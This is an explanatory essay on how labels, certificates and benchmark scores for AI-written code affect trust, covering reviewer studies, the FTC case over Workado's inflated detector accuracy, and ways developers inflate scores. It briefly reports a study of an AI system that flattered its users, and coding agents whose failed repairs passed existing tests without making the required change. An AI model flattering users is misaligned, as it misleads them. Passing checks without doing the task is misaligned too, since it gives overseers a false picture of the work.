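Reviewers say they are more cautious about changes written by AI than about those written by people. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked each the same questions about both kinds of change. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61% said they required more evidence. The share who would block a change while doubts remained rose from 19.4% for human authors to 43.9% for AI. More also said they would work through the critical cases themselves before approving an AI-written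 change.

These are self-reports, and experiments have found smaller effects. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision, which was correct in some cases and incorrect in others. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no detectable effect on decisions, but reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. For the maintainer, asking for a simpler change may help more than asking who wrote it.

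In another experiment, some people changed their minds because of a false label. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two possible fixes. After the participants had chosen a fix, the researchers told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored the information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted to a bias against AI.

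Earlier results that Rahman and colleagues review are just as mixed. In a 2020 experiment with 37 students, reviewers accepted changes labeled "machine" slightly less often. In a later experiment with 28 participants, those who knew a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing it. Labels can evidently help in some settings, but project teams can't assume that adding them will make reviewers find more flaws.

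Warnings can also change people's opinions without changing their behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. Labeling the system as an AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about the flattery or its effects reduced trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how much people followed the system's advice.

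### What people infer from a certificate

Certificates seem to have a different effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group had a human adviser, and the other three had an automated one. The researchers told the first of these three groups nothing about the adviser's quality, the second that the German testing organization TÜV had certified it, and the third that it had been mathematically proven correct.

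Neither assurance significantly changed people's trust or the amount they invested. The average investment was about €51,700 with no assurance, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. But people felt they understood the adviser better, even though they had learned very little about how it worked. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 2.95 with no assurance, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof.

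The certificate in this experiment came with a statement that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", FinBot being the adviser's name. Real labels seldom include such a disclaimer, so the study may underestimate how much a certificate without one misleads people. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which a seal for online shops raised shoppers' expectations of the products, although the seal concerned the shop's business and security practices. A customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and expects a secure program makes the same kind of mistake.

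These experiments show that people overrate insecure code and can misread seals. None of them attached a model's certificate or score to a piece of code and measured how thoroughly people then checked it, so we can only guess how a "certified safe AI" label would affect a reviewer.

### 98% accurate, on a different kind of text

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers and other writers. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers from deceptive advertising, took action against the company in 2025.

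According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built or trained the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and published it as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' own tests on academic text.

The students had also published results for non-academic text. On a mix of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written text, missing nearly half. If half of the texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same run, the model correctly identified about 95.8% of the human writing, so it rarely mislabeled human writing as AI.

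Even the FTC blurred this distinction while correcting an overstated accuracy figure. Its April 2025 announcement gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text and quoted an official who said it "did no better than a coin toss". That is about right for AI-written text, but the tool's overall accuracy was higher.

Workado's claim is a clear case of scope inflation, in which a seller advertises a narrow result as if it applied broadly. The students had measured the number Workado advertised, but they measured it on abstracts, while customers were submitting marketing copy. Workado also advertised that the tool could detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, which was unsupported because the students had trained the model only on text from ChatGPT.

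Workado may have misread the test results, although the word "academic" in the model's name was a strong hint. The FTC didn't need to decide whether it had, because it alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it, and any of these was enough. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing, but CyberScoop reports that it had to send its customers a letter saying, "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

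The final order, which the FTC approved 3-0 in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that the company must post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. These rules are sensible but came late, since the advertisements in the complaint had run until June 2024, ten months before the FTC announced its case.

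### Choosing the test, the model and the number

A developer can mislead buyers with a real score by running many tests and reporting only the best result. Suppose M's true security pass rate is 60%, and its developer runs ten independent tests of 100 tasks each. By chance alone, the results will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The best of the ten will average about 67.5%, which overstates M's true rate by 7.5 points.

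A developer can also choose a different model for each test. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the published results for the company's Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was not neutral, since he was starting a company with a rival approach to AI, but he was criticizing his own employer's work.

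Developers can combine the best scores from different versions of a model into a set that no single version achieved. If one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on security, and another scores 60% on coding and 80% on security, the developer can advertise 80% on both. Whichever version customers get will score only 60% on one of the two.

The choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of test. *Beyond Pass@k* reports a small trial in which an agent attempted five real repairs to a software project. On average, its code passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it completed only one of the five repairs, so a seller could truthfully advertise either an 80% test pass rate or a 20% repair rate. Two of the failed attempts passed every test of the software's existing behavior but didn't make the required change.

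The paper also shows how a respectable formula can produce a meaningless score. The measure pass@*k* estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* independent attempts succeeded, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The mistake is to count the tests on a single attempt as if they were separate attempts. Suppose one program passes 4 of its 10 tests. For *k* = 5, the formula gives 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%. If another program passes 2 of its 5 tests, the formula gives 100%. Both programs failed most of their tests, and neither score says how often the agent would finish a task. Someone could make this mistake innocently, and someone else could keep using the formula because the results look good.

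Tuning a model to a known test is harder to detect. For example, M's developer could train it on the published fixes for the 150 vulnerabilities in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. M's score might then rise from 25% to 90% because it had memorized the answers, while its score on new vulnerabilities stayed at 25%. Training on security fixes is generally a good idea, so it doesn't prove bad faith by itself. A buyer could ask for results on tasks written after M's training ended.

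### Old results and unchecked statements

A score can also become outdated when the model changes. For example, a company might switch its coding assistant from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.6 Luna but keep the old security score on its website. It would then probably be overstating its product's security, since the newer model did worse on most of the weaknesses that the Bochum team examined closely. The company might do this on purpose or forget to update the page.

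A certificate can go out of scope in a similar way. A company could certify the management of one AI service and then call itself a "certified AI company" in advertisements for everything it sells. (Passing off one model's output as another's is a cruder trick.)

Some claims go unchallenged because nobody checks them. Workado falsely said its detector was trained on "blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". Anyone who knew which model the company used could have discovered this from public information. A statement such as "trained only on licensed data" is often harder to check, because the developer may be the only party with the records.

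The privacy group EPIC argued in its comments on the case that average consumers can't investigate an AI company's claims or test their accuracy. It asked the FTC to make Workado submit its claims to an independent auditor. The order instead requires the company to keep its evidence, describe it publicly and report on its own compliance. This gives outsiders something to examine, but it still depends on someone choosing to do so.

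### Rewriting "built with certified safe AI"

Each part of the French company's label is vague. "Built with" could mean that M wrote one function or the whole program. "Certified" doesn't identify the certifier or what it examined. "Safe" has at least three meanings, and "AI" could be any version of any model.

With invented details, an honest replacement might look like this:

| Part | New wording |
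|---|---|
| Subject | This label is about our photo backup program. Model M wrote about a third of the code, and our programmers edited it. |
| Version | Program version 3.2.1. Model M, release of September 14, 2026. |
| Property | In our tests, nobody could open an account with a wrong password, an empty password or an expired session. |
| Conditions | We tested the desktop program with its default settings. We did not test the phone app. |
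| Date | We finished testing on November 24, 2026. |
| Checks on the program | Two programmers reviewed the login code. An outside firm attacked version 3.2 for five days and found two flaws. It confirmed that version 3.2.1 fixes both. |
| Not checked | We did not search the code for copies of other people's work. |

The certificate is gone because it isn't about the program. The company could add M's security score, with the test's name and date, but only to explain why it chose M.

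The label keeps M's name because the name would help if somebody later found a recurring flaw in that version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that records of origin also cover later changes by people, and that before adding a label, a team decide which review decision it should influence.

The new label is also easier to disprove. A customer can let a session expire and then try to use it again, but no experiment could refute "certified safe AI". This gives the company a reason to be careful, because a regulator or court can more easily act on a specific false statement.

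The company could still game the table by listing only the tests that the program passed. The last row makes this harder, but the company also chooses which omissions to admit. An outside firm that publishes its full findings would be a better safeguard.

### Are short labels useful anyway?

One objection to a table with seven rows is that hardly anyone will read it. A family that wants to protect its photos can't inspect the code or judge whether five days of attacks is a lot. A short label lets the family benefit from somebody else's knowledge. Without one, it might choose by price or the look of the website. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, some interviewees worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore the people who use AI products.

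Most buyers do need something short, but a short label helps only if good products are more likely to carry it than bad ones. Suppose 80 of 100 backup programs are secure. If 90% of the secure programs and 90% of the insecure ones can carry the label "built with certified safe AI", then 80% of the labeled programs are secure, the same share as among all 100, and a buyer learns nothing from the label. If a label instead requires an outside test that 90% of the secure programs pass but only 30% of the insecure ones do, then 72 secure programs and 6 insecure ones will carry it, so about 92% of the labeled programs are secure.

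The current label is probably close to the useless kind, because any company that uses a model from a certified developer can print it, however bad its own code is. The experiment with the automated adviser also suggests that if people feel they understand a product better after seeing a certificate, they may stop looking for information that would help them.

The company can keep its label short by naming the version tested, the type of test and the date. "Version 3.2.1: outside security test, November 2026" is about as long as a slogan, and a link could lead to the full table. Most customers would never open the table, but a journalist or a competitor might, and one careful reader can expose a false claim for everyone else. The FTC's order similarly makes Workado post its evidence where anyone can read it.

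Customers would still have to trust the outside firm. In the same interviews, people named responsible authorities and their own experience as the main reasons to trust an AI system, so an unknown tester might not reassure them much. When it released version 3.3, the company would also have to remove the label or pay for another test.
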